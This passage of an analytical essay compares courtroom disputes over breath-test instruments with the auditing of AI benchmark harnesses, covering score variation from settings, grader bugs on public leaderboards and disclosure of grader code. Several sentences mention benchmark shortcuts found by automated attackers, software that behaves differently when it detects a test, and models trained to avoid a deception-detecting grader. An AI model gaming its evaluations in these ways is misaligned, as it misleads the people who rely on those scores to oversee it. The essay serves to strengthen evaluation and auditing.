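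The Odessa Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in another case reported by SUD.UA. The device showed 28°C, but the defence said the true temperature was 18°C. The court noted that the figure was listed as "device temperature", which may differ from the air temperature. It added that the device had a valid calibration certificate, and that a result of 0.31 would exceed the limit even with a 10 per cent error.

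The Odessa reasoning seems stronger. If the Poltava printout also gave the device's own temperature, a device from a heated patrol car could show 11 degrees in freezing weather without any fault. Ordinary error would not have cleared the Poltava driver either, because the largest allowances that SUD.UA lists, 0.06 per mille plus 10 per cent, would still leave a result of about 0.32. But those allowances describe a working device, so they don't limit the error if the sensor was broken. A roadside control test would have helped settle the matter, because the device would have measured a known sample in the same cold.

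Courts can also require a second method when test conditions are poor. In a third case, the printout showed 2°C and the result was only slightly over the limit. The Odessa court held that the police should have sent the driver for a medical examination.

Radio interference became a concern in 1982, when the manufacturer of the Breathalyzer warned that transmitters could disturb some models. Police stations have many radios, and a strong signal can induce a current in the instrument's circuits that looks like part of the measurement. Manufacturers now shield the electronics, and many instruments stop the test when their antenna picks up a strong signal. A control test would detect interference that lasted throughout the procedure, but it could miss a short burst while the driver was blowing.

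### Why two breaths must agree

A second breath sample helps catch errors that change within a few minutes. Mouth alcohol fades, a radio transmission ends, and a driver who did not blow properly the first time may do so the second. In *Romano v. Kimmelman* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted two Breathalyzer readings within 0.01 of each other as a safeguard against radio interference.

The amount of error a duplicate test can miss depends on the permitted difference between readings and the time between breaths. Assume again that mouth alcohol halves every two and a half minutes, and that the breaths are three minutes apart. Mouth alcohol that adds 0.050 to the first reading adds about 0.022 to the second, and the difference of 0.028 exceeds a permitted difference of 0.02. If it adds only 0.030 to the first reading, it adds 0.013 to the second, and the difference of 0.017 passes.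 A driver with a true level of 0.070 would then get readings of 0.100 and 0.083, both over the legal limit. The duplicate test therefore works best as a backup to the observation period and would be a poor replacement for it.

Agreement between repeated tests also cannot reveal an error that stays the same from one test to the next, such as the one New Jersey feared from its simulators. In an AI evaluation, a misleading prompt or a missing tool would likewise affect every attempt.

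### The settings of an AI run

An evaluator chooses the prompt wording, the tools, the time and text limits, the computer and the number of attempts. Each choice can change the result.

The wording of an instruction can affect how an AI agent performs, even when the meaning stays the same. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers found that agents often coped well with technical failures such as timeouts but could fail when somebody rephrased an instruction.

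Text limits are counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that reasons in writing before it acts can run out of tokens before it finishes. The company that hosts the model can also affect the results, because providers may run the same model with compressed weights or allow it to read less text at once.

The effect of the number of attempts is easy to calculate. If a model has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

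pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The same behaviour can produce different scores, depending on the scoring rule. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has a pass@5 of 67 per cent, but its score falls to 6 per cent if the evaluator requires success in most of the five attempts.

### An experiment with computer memory

Evaluators have paid less attention to the computer on which the test runs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that resource settings alone changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer.

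Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure problems. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of processing power and memory. Terminal-Bench recommended an amount of these resources for each task. Anthropic's system treated this amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, so it killed any container that exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly. The leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Both systems followed the same specification, but the figure meant something different in each, just as a temperature on a breath-test printout can refer to the air or the device.

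The engineers then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No cap | 0.5% | About 6 percentage points higher |

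Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra room mostly prevented crashes. It did not significantly raise the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. This is a reason not to correct the score by leaving out crashed attempts. With 5.8 per cent of attempts crashing, doing so would raise a score of 60 per cent to nearly 64, and the experiment gives little reason to believe that gain is real.

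Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would leave more than 2 points of the increase unexplained. Anthropic attributes these to approaches that need generous resources. On one statistical task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container ran out of memory before the model had written any of its solution. A model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could still succeed, so the limit changed which skill the task tested.

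The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix faults in real software. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. The engineers also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because of server traffic, but did not measure this.

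The 6-point gap is between the two extreme settings, and the spread across the moderate settings was just under 2 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched. It also recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount and the ceiling separately, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

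### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

The benchmark's maintainers adopted this method, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments. According to Terminal-Bench's version 4.0 announcement, the team ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose settings that would not affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

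The same limit can affect some models more than others, just as the requirement for 1.5 litres of breath can be harder for some people to meet. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes hit the time limit or its limit on output tokens. The maintainers say a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but they had not switched it on.

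Version 4.0 also has a rule for when old scores remain usable. If a change affects what the model faces, such as a task, a prompt or the memory available, evaluators must run the test again. If only the grader changes, they can regrade the existing attempts. If only documentation or similar details change, the old results stand. This partly solves the problem of approving a harness that engineers alter every week, because evaluators repeat only as much work as the kind of change requires. The rule will get regular use, since Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page already lists a version 4.1.

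### What the official guidance asks for

NIST published a draft guide to these choices, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It contains voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed a guide for outside evaluators (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network's guide, *Best Practice*, covers automated tests of language models but leaves tests of agents mostly to other guides, including NIST's.

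| Condition | NIST draft | International network |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Examine how sensitive the results are to wording | Fix or adapt them depending on the goal, and record each change and its effect |
| Attempts | Weigh the reduction in uncertainty against the cost | Run several per task, and state how the score combines them |
| Resources | Covers token, time and cost budgets, and when to stop | Report the reasoning effort and the company hosting the model |
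| Records | Document the settings, and consider publishing results for each task | Keep full logs with the versions of the model and the code |

The entries for NIST rely partly on responses to the draft from the Princeton researchers and, for the budgets, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further by making repeated runs a basic requirement and having evaluators deliberately vary the prompts, data formats and technical failures that a model encounters.

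The similarity between the two guides is weak evidence that experts agreed independently. The network built on the NIST draft, and NIST (2026) had already described the network's early consensus as reflecting NIST's own work. Neither guide sets a standard condition comparable to the fifteen minutes of observation before a breath test. They mostly advise evaluators to choose settings that suit their purpose and to record them. An auditor can use the guides to find undocumented settings, but they provide little basis for rejecting a setting once it has been recorded.

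NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, the network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December. The centre responsible has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 24 November it published a separate draft on studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task, with comments open until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

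### Standard conditions and best performance

A breath-test protocol is designed to test every driver under the same conditions, so that two people with the same alcohol level get about the same result. A test for dangerous capabilities is meant to measure the model's best performance instead, because an attacker can rewrite the prompt, add tools, use more computing power and keep trying. A fixed protocol can therefore give repeatable results and still understate the danger.

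Suppose a model has a 3 per cent chance of completing an attack on each attempt, and the protocol allows ten attempts. The chance that the evaluator sees no success is 0.97^10, or 74 per cent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences for the attacker, which would not hold if a failed attack alerted the defenders.

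A model can score zero because of the test conditions. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, and models then solved several that no model had solved before. The largest gains came on tasks where outdated software, unsuitable resources or poor instructions had caused failures. If those tasks had tested dangerous capabilities, people could have taken the earlier zeros as reassurance.

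The International Network usefully separates grading from the conditions under which a model answers. Grading should always be the same, so that differences between scores don't come from the judge. The conditions can vary with the aim of the test, because a model's performance on a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

Standard conditions for the model are still useful. Without them, nobody can tell whether a new model scored higher because it was more capable or because its testers worked harder. An evaluator could therefore use a fixed protocol to compare models and a best-effort search to inform the release decision.

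Searching for the best conditions can introduce error, because a prompt adjusted until the model passes a particular set of tasks may suit only those tasks. The network therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. This works for a large benchmark, but with a set like OpenAI's 20 browser flaws it would leave only four to six tasks for the final score. For such a small set, it may be better to write new tasks for tuning and keep the original ones for scoring.

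The evaluator also has to decide when to stop searching. A breath instrument accepts a sample once the alcohol level has flattened, but an evaluator who raises the budget only until the score flattens could miss later gains. In Anthropic's experiment, the success rate was roughly flat up to three times the recommended resources and then began to climb, so an evaluator who stopped at the flat stretch would have missed almost 4 points. It would be safer to test at least one budget far above the point where the score seems to level off, and to report any failure with the largest budget tried, so that a release committee doesn't mistake "not within 100 attempts" for "not at all".

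## The software inside the instrument and who may inspect it

The sensor in a breath instrument produces only an electrical signal. Software checks that the driver blew for long enough, corrects the signal, compares the two breaths and calculates the number on the printout. A control test runs only part of this code, so an error that arises in unusual circumstances can go undetected through years of successful calibration. In the 2000s drivers began asking to see the source code, the human-readable instructions behind the program, and manufacturers and prosecutors resisted.

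### A code review in New Jersey

When New Jersey replaced its ageing Breathalyzers with Dräger's Alcotest 7110, twenty drivers challenged the new instrument. The state Supreme Court asked a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hear the evidence. After four months of testimony, King found the Alcotest reliable, subject to conditions, although Dräger had not given the experts its code. The company called the code proprietary, and the defence lawyer Evan Levow objected on constitutional grounds (Insurance Journal, *N.J. Weighs Reliability of Drunk Driver Testing Machine*, 2007).

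Dräger then joined the case, and the court sent the case back to King so that the defence could examine the code. The New Jersey Supreme Court's order in *State v. Chun* gave an independent software house 90 days to report on the code, without requiring Dräger to publish it. King then had 14 days to say whether the report changed his conclusions.

The review found one error that could change a result, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The Alcotest requires a third breath when the first two do not agree. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold, could then make the final result wrong. An ordinary control test would not have revealed this error, because it depended on the number of breaths, not the alcohol in the chamber.

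The error affected only the final result. The infrared and fuel-cell measurements on the same printout were correct, so the court ordered the state to recalculate every pending three-breath result with a corrective formula. Ten years later, in *Cassidy*, this kind of correction was impossible because nobody had recorded the missing temperatures.

The case also showed that the installed software allowed readings from two breaths to differ by twice as much as the court considered acceptable. The court told the state to recheck old results against the narrower range, and it barred prosecutors from using results that fell outside it as proof of a per se offence. The instrument was also running with its catastrophic error detection disabled, and the court wanted that detection switched back on so that a serious fault would shut the machine down.

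The defence argued that two calculations inflated the results. One corrects for ageing fuel cells, and the other gives more weight to the later part of a breath. The court accepted both, because old fuel cells read low and the later air comes from deeper in the lungs. It also declined to impose a programming standard, since the reviewers had found few actual errors.

For future versions, the court required the state to lock the software so that only the manufacturer could change it, to print the version number on every report, and to notify the public and the state bar of revisions. Dräger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training comparable to what it gave the state.

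The court limited its findings to the model it had examined, the Dräger 7110. When Dräger discontinued that model, the state had to return to the New Jersey Supreme Court to ask about its replacement, the 9510, in *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham*.

### Minnesota upholds the numbers

In 2006 a Minnesota driver, Dale Underdahl, asked for the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, and a year later the state's highest court let an order in his favour stand. In 2009 the court required people charged with drink-driving who wanted the code to show that it could help their defence. According to MPR News' *Court allows challenge to breathalyzer's reliability* (2009), Timothy Brunner had shown this, but Underdahl, in a second case, had not. Applied strictly, this requirement would be circular, because it is hard to identify a fault in code that nobody outside the company has read. Brunner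 met it with evidence that an analysis of the code could reveal whether the instrument was reliable.

Requests for the code became a routine defence tactic, and judges granted them in more than 4,200 cases. In January 2010 the Supreme Court assigned the disputes to a single judge, who held a hearing that December on 1,113 pages of code.

The drivers had hired Computer Forensic Services to review the code, and the firm concluded that the instruments gave valid measurements. The drivers then continued with other experts. One of them, Timothy Black, spent six and a half hours with the code in Kentucky, the manufacturer's home state, and ran his own experiments. He testified that the software did not detect an unplugged heater, and that the radio detector responded only to frequencies of 148 to 156 megahertz, while mobile phones operated at around 900. The state's three experts answered that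 none of this made the instrument report a wrong number.

One fault that did have practical consequences was in the 240 software, a version that could label an adequate breath a "deficient sample", depending on how hard the driver blew. The state's experts said this happened only when someone blew extraordinarily hard. But in Minnesota, failing to give an adequate sample counts as refusing the test, which is itself an offence, so the false label could put a driver at risk of conviction without any alcohol reading.

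In *In Re* (2012), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's rulings, with three justices dissenting. Denning (2013) writes in *Breath Tests* that the state "mostly won". Under the rulings, numerical readings were admissible, and defendants could not present the alleged code defects at their own trials. But a report of a deficient sample was unreliable unless other evidence showed that the software had not caused it.

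Admitting the readings seems right because the defence's own reviewer had endorsed them. Keeping the alleged defects from juries is harder to justify, and Washington's statute leaves such complaints to the jury. Still, one thorough review was a better use of effort than 4,200 separate ones. AI evaluators could likewise share one review of a widely used harness, though they would have to repeat it when the code changed.

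### Rounding and cutting off in Washington

Software can also work exactly as the buyer ordered and still violate a published rule. The Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Keller* (2024) traces one such conflict to the state's purchase of the Dräger 9510. The state's 2008 specification asked for an instrument that cut the average off at four decimal places, and Dräger supplied one. In 2010 the state toxicologist, who had helped write the specification, issued a regulation that called for rounding instead. A reviewer who compared the code only with the specification would have missed the conflict.

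To test whether the samples agree, the instrument measures each of two breaths in two ways, averages the four results, and checks whether each is within 10 per cent of the average. Results of 0.091, 0.094, 0.112 and 0.112 would fail, because their average is about 0.102 and 0.091 is 11 per cent below it.

| Step | Machine | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four results | 0.10225 | 0.10225 |
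| Average to four decimal places | 0.1022 (cut off) | 0.1023 (rounded) |
| Lower limit: average × 0.9, cut to three places | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| Upper limit: average × 1.1, cut to three places | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Lowest result, 0.091 | Accepted | Rejected |

In this invented case, the machine would report a result over the legal limit from a test that the regulation treats as invalid. Such cases must be very rare. The Washington State Patrol reviewed 81,000 tests and found none that the machine had accepted but the rounding rule would have rejected. If those tests were typical, this probably happens in fewer than about 1 in 27,000 tests.

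The Kitsap County District Court excluded Keller's result in 2022, although rounding would have given him the same average. It refused to make an exception for errors that did not harm the defendant, because the legislature had left the choice of method to the toxicologist and judges could not substitute their own. The toxicologist had also signed a false declaration in 2015 that all approved instruments followed the regulation, which the state's licensing department had used in thousands of hearings on suspending drivers' licences.

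The state Supreme Court reversed the ruling in April 2024. The regulation said that the average "will be calculated" but did not say who had to calculate it, or when, so an expert could do the arithmetic correctly at trial. The justices distinguished this from cases such as *Baker*, in which officers had not observed the driver for long enough. Unlike a calculation, that observation cannot be done later.

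Both *Chun* and *Keller* suggest a rule for auditing AI evaluations. If a harness calculated a score wrongly from sound records, evaluators can recalculate it. If the fault spoiled the attempts themselves, or if the records are missing, they need to run the test again. The rule works only if the harness keeps the underlying records, and a reader who has only the final score can't apply it.

### Ireland and the argument over secrecy

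On 2 May 2022 Irish police arrested Patrick James Flanagan, and an Evidenser machine at Thurles station measured 66 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, three times the limit of 22. Flanagan appealed against his conviction and asked to have the machine inspected, including its software. In March 2025 Judge Catherine Staines of the Circuit Court agreed, as reported in The Irish Times' *Landmark court ruling means alleged drink drivers can inspect breathalyser machines* (2025). The Director of Public Prosecutions challenged the ruling and lost in the High Court in August 2026.

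The defence relied mainly on the fact that breath, unlike blood, leaves no sample to retest. In 2016 the Irish Supreme Court had quashed a conviction because the trial court would not order an inspection of the machine, according to Decisis' *Drink driving accused was entitled to inspection of intoxilyser machine*. Irish law also presumes that the printout is correct, and Staines reasoned that a driver could not rebut that presumption without inspecting the machine.

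The defence's engineer, Mark Jordan, pointed out that the machine subtracts 17.5 per cent from a driver's result as a safety margin but not from the results of its calibration and control tests. He also cited Volkswagen, which had programmed its cars to give false readings in emissions tests. The example is useful for auditing AI because it shows that software can behave differently when it detects a test.

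The defence solicitor Horan sets out the state's objections in *Drink driving defendants win right to inspect Garda breathalysers*. Nearly three years had passed, during which the machine had moved between stations, run hundreds of tests and received a new gas canister. Removing parts might ruin the €12,000 device. The contract with the software's supplier, Autosober, also barred disclosure. Jordan replied that the software was presumably the same, and that if moving the machine could affect its accuracy, that was another reason to examine it.

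The Medical Bureau of Road Safety, which is responsible for the machines, was willing to allow supervised tests with known quantities of alcohol. These tests would have been a sensible way to look for a calibration error, but they could easily have missed a fault like New Jersey's, which appeared only on a third breath.

In the High Court, the prosecution said inspecting every machine in the country would cost more than €1 million. Judge Anthony Barr rejected all its arguments, according to WLR FM's *Drink drive appeals have the right to get breathalysers tested*. He agreed with Staines that if the law entitled drivers to an inspection, the bureau should have negotiated a contract that gave access to the software. Staines had suggested that the contract could let a defendant's engineer read the code while forbidding any other use of it. *DPP loses challenge to court order allowing convicted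 drink-driver to examine breathalyser* (McCarthaigh, 2026) reports that the decision may affect dozens of other cases.

English judges have been less receptive. The High Court in England quashed disclosure orders that a district judge had made in two breath-test cases.

Flanagan's own case for inspection looks weak. The machine would have had to read three times too high to wrongly put him over the limit, and the one anomaly that Jordan found, a calibration check 11.1 per cent below the expected value, suggested that it was reading too low. The public benefit is a better argument. The same program presumably runs on every Evidenser in the country, and Staines noted that a machine that withstood scrutiny would help the state in all future cases.

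Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to keep their code secret. A competitor could copy it, and someone who knew its weaknesses might tamper with an instrument or learn how to lower a reading. These risks justify limits on who reads the code and what they may do with it, but an independent reviewer bound to confidentiality adds little to either risk. The cost of inspection is a much stronger objection to dismantling hardware than to reviewing software, because each machine can develop its own faults, while one software review covers every machine running the same version.

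### What validation can miss

Courts that refuse access to code usually rely on validation studies, in which scientists run the software on samples with known contents. Disputes over DNA software show the limits of this approach.

TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyses samples containing DNA from several people. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed than if an unrelated person had. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check that contributors get high ratios and everyone else gets low ones. But no reference sample has a true likelihood ratio of ten million, so the size of the number is much harder to check than a breath reading.

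American courts have disagreed about whether the defence also needs the code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court drew on the experience of *Chun* and ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. Cybergenetics, the program's maker, had offered a supervised reading of the roughly 170,000 lines of code, on terms that included liability of $1 million if secrets leaked. A year later, in *People v. Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in a murder case even though the defence had not seen the code. It relied on the program's acceptance among scientists and on validation studies, several of which the company's founder had co-written.

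A validation study also covers only the version tested. New York City's crime laboratory obtained state approval for its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in 2010 and later modified it. In 2016 a federal judge gave the defence access to the code, and the defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function that could drop some data from the calculation. The original validation could not show what the modified program would do. Evaluation harnesses change more often, so they are more exposed to this problem.

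*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), by Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, proposes a different kind of test, in which the defence can search for conditions relevant to its own case under which the software performs badly. A validation study might report 10 errors in 1,000 samples, or 1 per cent. If 8 of those errors came from the 20 samples most like the evidence in a case, the error rate relevant to the defendant would be 40 per cent. The search requires a working copy of the program and samples with known answers, but not necessarily the source code.

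The proposal suits AI evaluation well. An auditor would look for the models, scaffolds or tasks on which a grader is most often wrong, instead of asking whether it is right on average. Chen's audit with planted faults was partly such a search, but Chen chose the faults in advance.

### An audit of two agent leaderboards

AI leaderboards can have undetected errors even when their operators are open about their methods. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton, publishes its code and its records of what each model did. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used such public files to recheck HAL and the leaderboard for the benchmark τ²-bench, without running any models.

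HAL had tested nine models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that Chen audited, with each of two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and Generalist is meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could reasonably have concluded that using a general-purpose scaffold greatly reduces accuracy.

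The gap came from the grader, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. A conversation ends this way when the model calls certain tools, such as one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without waiting for a reply, so the grader never ran and HAL stored the attempt as a failure. The grader ran on 98 per cent of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51 per cent of Generalist's.

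When Liu graded the missing attempts under the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30 to 43 per cent, tying the other scaffold overall. It still trailed the other scaffold with seven of the nine models, down from eight, but most of those gaps were too small to be meaningful.

The tie does not show that the two scaffolds are equally good. Most of the gain came from tasks that pass if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could have passed many of them. On tasks that required a change to the database, Generalist's pass rate rose only from 28 to 33 per cent. But those gains were real, because all 23 newly passing attempts had made the required change.

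Minnesota's false "deficient sample" reports came from a similar mistake. In both cases, the software turned a missing measurement into a result that counted against the subject. The Minnesota court required other evidence before anyone relied on such a report. A leaderboard could take similar care by listing ungraded attempts separately instead of scoring them as zero.

HAL also reports what each run cost, and some of those figures were double the true amount. Its logging software could record the same call to a model at two levels, and HAL added both. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly doubled usage and 46 were correct. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99, and either price would look plausible to a reader. Because only some costs were doubled, the error distorted the comparison between models, making some look like worse value relative to others.

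The records of the models' actions were unreliable too. When τ-bench's grader runs its reference solution, the environment adds those steps to the model's list of actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68 per cent of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them the model had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. Someone who studied these records, or trained a new model on them, would have mistaken the grader's work for the model's.

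The errors on τ²-bench came from regrading old attempts with newer software. Its maintainers announced one software change, to the banking tasks, and published the scores before and after. The change was correct, but it moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A less prominent change to the airline tasks reversed 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction.

The largest error affected telecom tasks. The regrading program identified one mode of testing by checking for a particular agent name, but four files used a closely related name. The program therefore rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools, and every action that needed them failed. It printed warnings but still produced a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99 per cent to 17 per cent.

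Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October HAL's maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three and added warnings to the leaderboard. Their response was fast and open, but they have not changed the archived records or recalculated the costs, and anyone who downloaded the data earlier will not see the warnings. By 3 November the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

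Liu's method also needed correcting. The first version of the audit counted an attempt as graded only if the grader's steps came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 Generalist attempts where those steps came in the middle. Liu has since posted a correction. To check the revised method, Liu reran the grader on all 1,951 graded records and got the original verdict every time.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects many more, because other benchmarks also grade only at the end of a conversation, log calls at several levels and revise their graders. That is plausible, particularly since these four errors took only a few days to find. None of the four changes which generation of models is strongest, but a 13-point gap could easily affect a developer's choice of scaffold.

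The proposed remedies would take little work. Leaderboards would report the share of attempts graded, count each call once, label every action with who took it, and name the version of the grader behind each score. Each regrade would list the verdicts it changed and would stop if too many actions failed. The downloadable data would include corrections. New Jersey imposed the same version-label requirement on Dräger's printouts in 2008.

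HAL's openness made the audit possible but did not prevent the errors. Liu points out that people who rerun published code reproduce its mistakes. Somebody has to recalculate the scores using a separate method, and at HAL that depended on a volunteer.

### Opening the grader but not the questions

AI evaluators often keep test items private for a reason that breath-test manufacturers lack. A model trained on a benchmark's tasks can get a score that overstates its ability. In tests of dangerous capabilities, publishing the tasks and successful attempts could also give an attacker useful instructions.

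But a harness has several parts, and most of them do not contain the answers. The table suggests who could see each part.

| Part | Errors an outsider could find | Main risk of disclosure | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader code without the answers | Skipped attempts, hidden crashes | Developers tune models to its quirks | Public |
| Versions, settings and share of attempts graded | Scores that are not comparable | Very small | Public |
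| A way to submit finished attempts | Correct work that fails, or idle attempts that pass | Repeated submissions reveal answers | Approved reviewers, with a limit on submissions |
| Tasks and reference solutions | Wrong answer keys, unclear instructions | Models train on them | Reviewers bound to confidentiality |
| Full records of attempts | Solved tasks marked as failures | Reveals tasks and possibly dangerous methods | Bound reviewers; public once the tasks are retired |

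Two of HAL's errors would have been visible from the public rows alone. Any reader would have been suspicious of a low score next to "51 per cent graded", and the code that added up the costs can be public because it contains no test questions. Finding the grader's steps in the models' records required access to those records. HAL encrypts them but publishes the means to decrypt them. This may keep them out of training data collected automatically from the web, but it would not stop a developer who wanted to train on them.

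The grading code and the answers can be separated only if engineers design the harness that way. Many graders have the answers written into their code, so nobody can publish the code without also publishing the answers. Keeping the answers in a separate file would usually solve this, and would take little extra work if the designers did it from the start.

Publishing the answer-free code seems better than hiding it for most graders, provided that the maintainers fix the flaws people report. The best argument against publishing is that people could use the code to find shortcuts, and BenchJack showed how easily an automated attacker can exploit benchmarks. But a developer who trains a model against a hidden grader may find the same shortcuts by trial and error, while honest reviewers cannot see them. A grader that looks for signs of deception might be an exception, because a developer could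 train a model to avoid those signs.

Publishing the code also does not prove that it produced a particular score. New Jersey dealt with this by locking the software and printing its version on each report. An AI evaluator could publish digital fingerprints of the grader and the secret tasks before a run, and have the harness write the same fingerprints into its log. A reviewer with access to the files could later confirm that they match the fingerprints. This would reveal whether someone had altered the grader after seeing the results, as long as the developer could not also rewrite the log.

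## Maintenance logs, custody and how long a result stays good

Laboratories and police forces keep a file on each breath-test machine's history. A reviewer needs that file to judge whether the machine at a particular police station was working on the night of an arrest, because reading the instrument's software doesn't show this.

### What the file contains

The as-found readings on a calibration certificate can show that the instrument had drifted while the police were using it. The repair history can show a recurring fault. Operator records show whether the person who ran the test held a valid permit that day. Lot numbers identify the batch of each reference solution or gas, so if a supplier discovers that it mixed a batch badly, the laboratory can find every instrument that relied on that batch.

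The North Dakota Attorney General's *Intoxilyzer 8000 Annual Inspection* (2026), a form completed in June, records a check in which the examiner measured a solution with a low alcohol concentration. The examiner wrote down the solution's lot number and expiry date, and the serial number of the simulator that held it. The result had to be within 0.005 of the known value. A second, handwritten set of entries appears to record the same check after an adjustment.

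The instrument also stores data from past tests, which can show a trend that a single printout would not. Suppose the control gas is 0.080 and the permitted margin is 0.005. Control readings of 0.080 in January, 0.078 in April and 0.076 in July all pass, but together they suggest that the instrument will fail by October. Such data can be difficult to get into court. In a 2014 Minnesota case published by Justia, the defence tried to introduce a usage report that listed a driver's samples alongside other results from the same machine, and the state objected that the report lacked foundation.

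Minnesota typically recertifies its instruments once a year, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *BCA stands behind disputed DWI tests as ‘accurate and reliable’* (2025). The interval between checks limits how many results a hidden fault can affect. If a check finds that an instrument reads high, nobody knows when the error began, so every test since the last good check is in doubt. Minnesota's 220 or so instruments perform about 19,000 tests a year, or roughly 86 each. A fault found at a yearly check could put up to about 86 tests per instrument in doubt, compared with about seven for a monthly check like Florida's. A control test with every breath reduces the number to one, but only for faults that a control test can detect.

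A repair ends the calibration interval early. A new lamp or detector changes how much signal a given amount of alcohol produces, so the old calibration no longer applies.

### The wrong numbers in Minnesota

In 2025 the defence lawyer Chuck Ramsay, while handling two drink-driving cases in Aitkin County, Minnesota, discovered that the serial numbers for the instruments' gas cylinders were wrong. He found the fault even though the *Keller* litigation in Washington suggested that opponents rarely find hidden ones, probably because it was visible in ordinary records and not only in source code.

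The officer who installed a cylinder typed its number and alcohol concentration into the instrument. The instrument used those values in every control test until somebody replaced the cylinder, so one typing error could affect months of tests.

Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension learned of the problem in September. On 10 October it suspended all use of the instruments until local agencies had checked their cylinder data, as it announced in *BCA orders immediate statewide inspection of DWI testing instruments* (2025). Officials called this "a simple five minute" check, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota BCA identifies more cases impacted by breathalyzer errors* (2025). From then on, only the Bureau's own staff could change cylinders. The number of affected cases rose from about 275 in mid-October to 392 by the end of the month and 455 on 6 November.

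On its summary page, the Bureau describes the mistake as cylinders "being installed incorrectly", but in its news releases it describes data entry errors, in which trained operators typed the wrong alcohol concentration. Which description is right determines whether anyone can correct the results afterwards.

If only the typed number was wrong, the instrument still measured gas of known concentration and stored the reading, so a scientist can recheck the control against the correct value. Suppose an officer installs a cylinder labelled 0.082 but enters 0.078, and the permitted margin is 0.005. A reading of 0.080 passes against either value. A reading of 0.076 passes against the typed value but is 0.006 below the correct one, so the control should have failed. This check is impossible if the cylinder held gas of unknown concentration, because there is no correct value to substitute.

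On 31 October the Bureau announced that its scientists had recalculated all the identified tests with the correct concentrations. It reported that every control was within the permitted margin and concluded that the drivers' results were accurate (Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, *BCA verifies results of DWI tests in question, finds they are accurate*, 2025). That announcement cannot have covered the 63 cases the Bureau added six days later.

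Ramsay was not convinced and complained that the Bureau had "produced nothing to review". He had earlier called the results "unsupportable in court". He also pointed out that the instruments had been in use for about 13 years and that nobody knew how many older tests had the same problem. The law firm Leverson Budke argues that taking cylinder changes away from the police amounts to admitting that the old system was inadequate.

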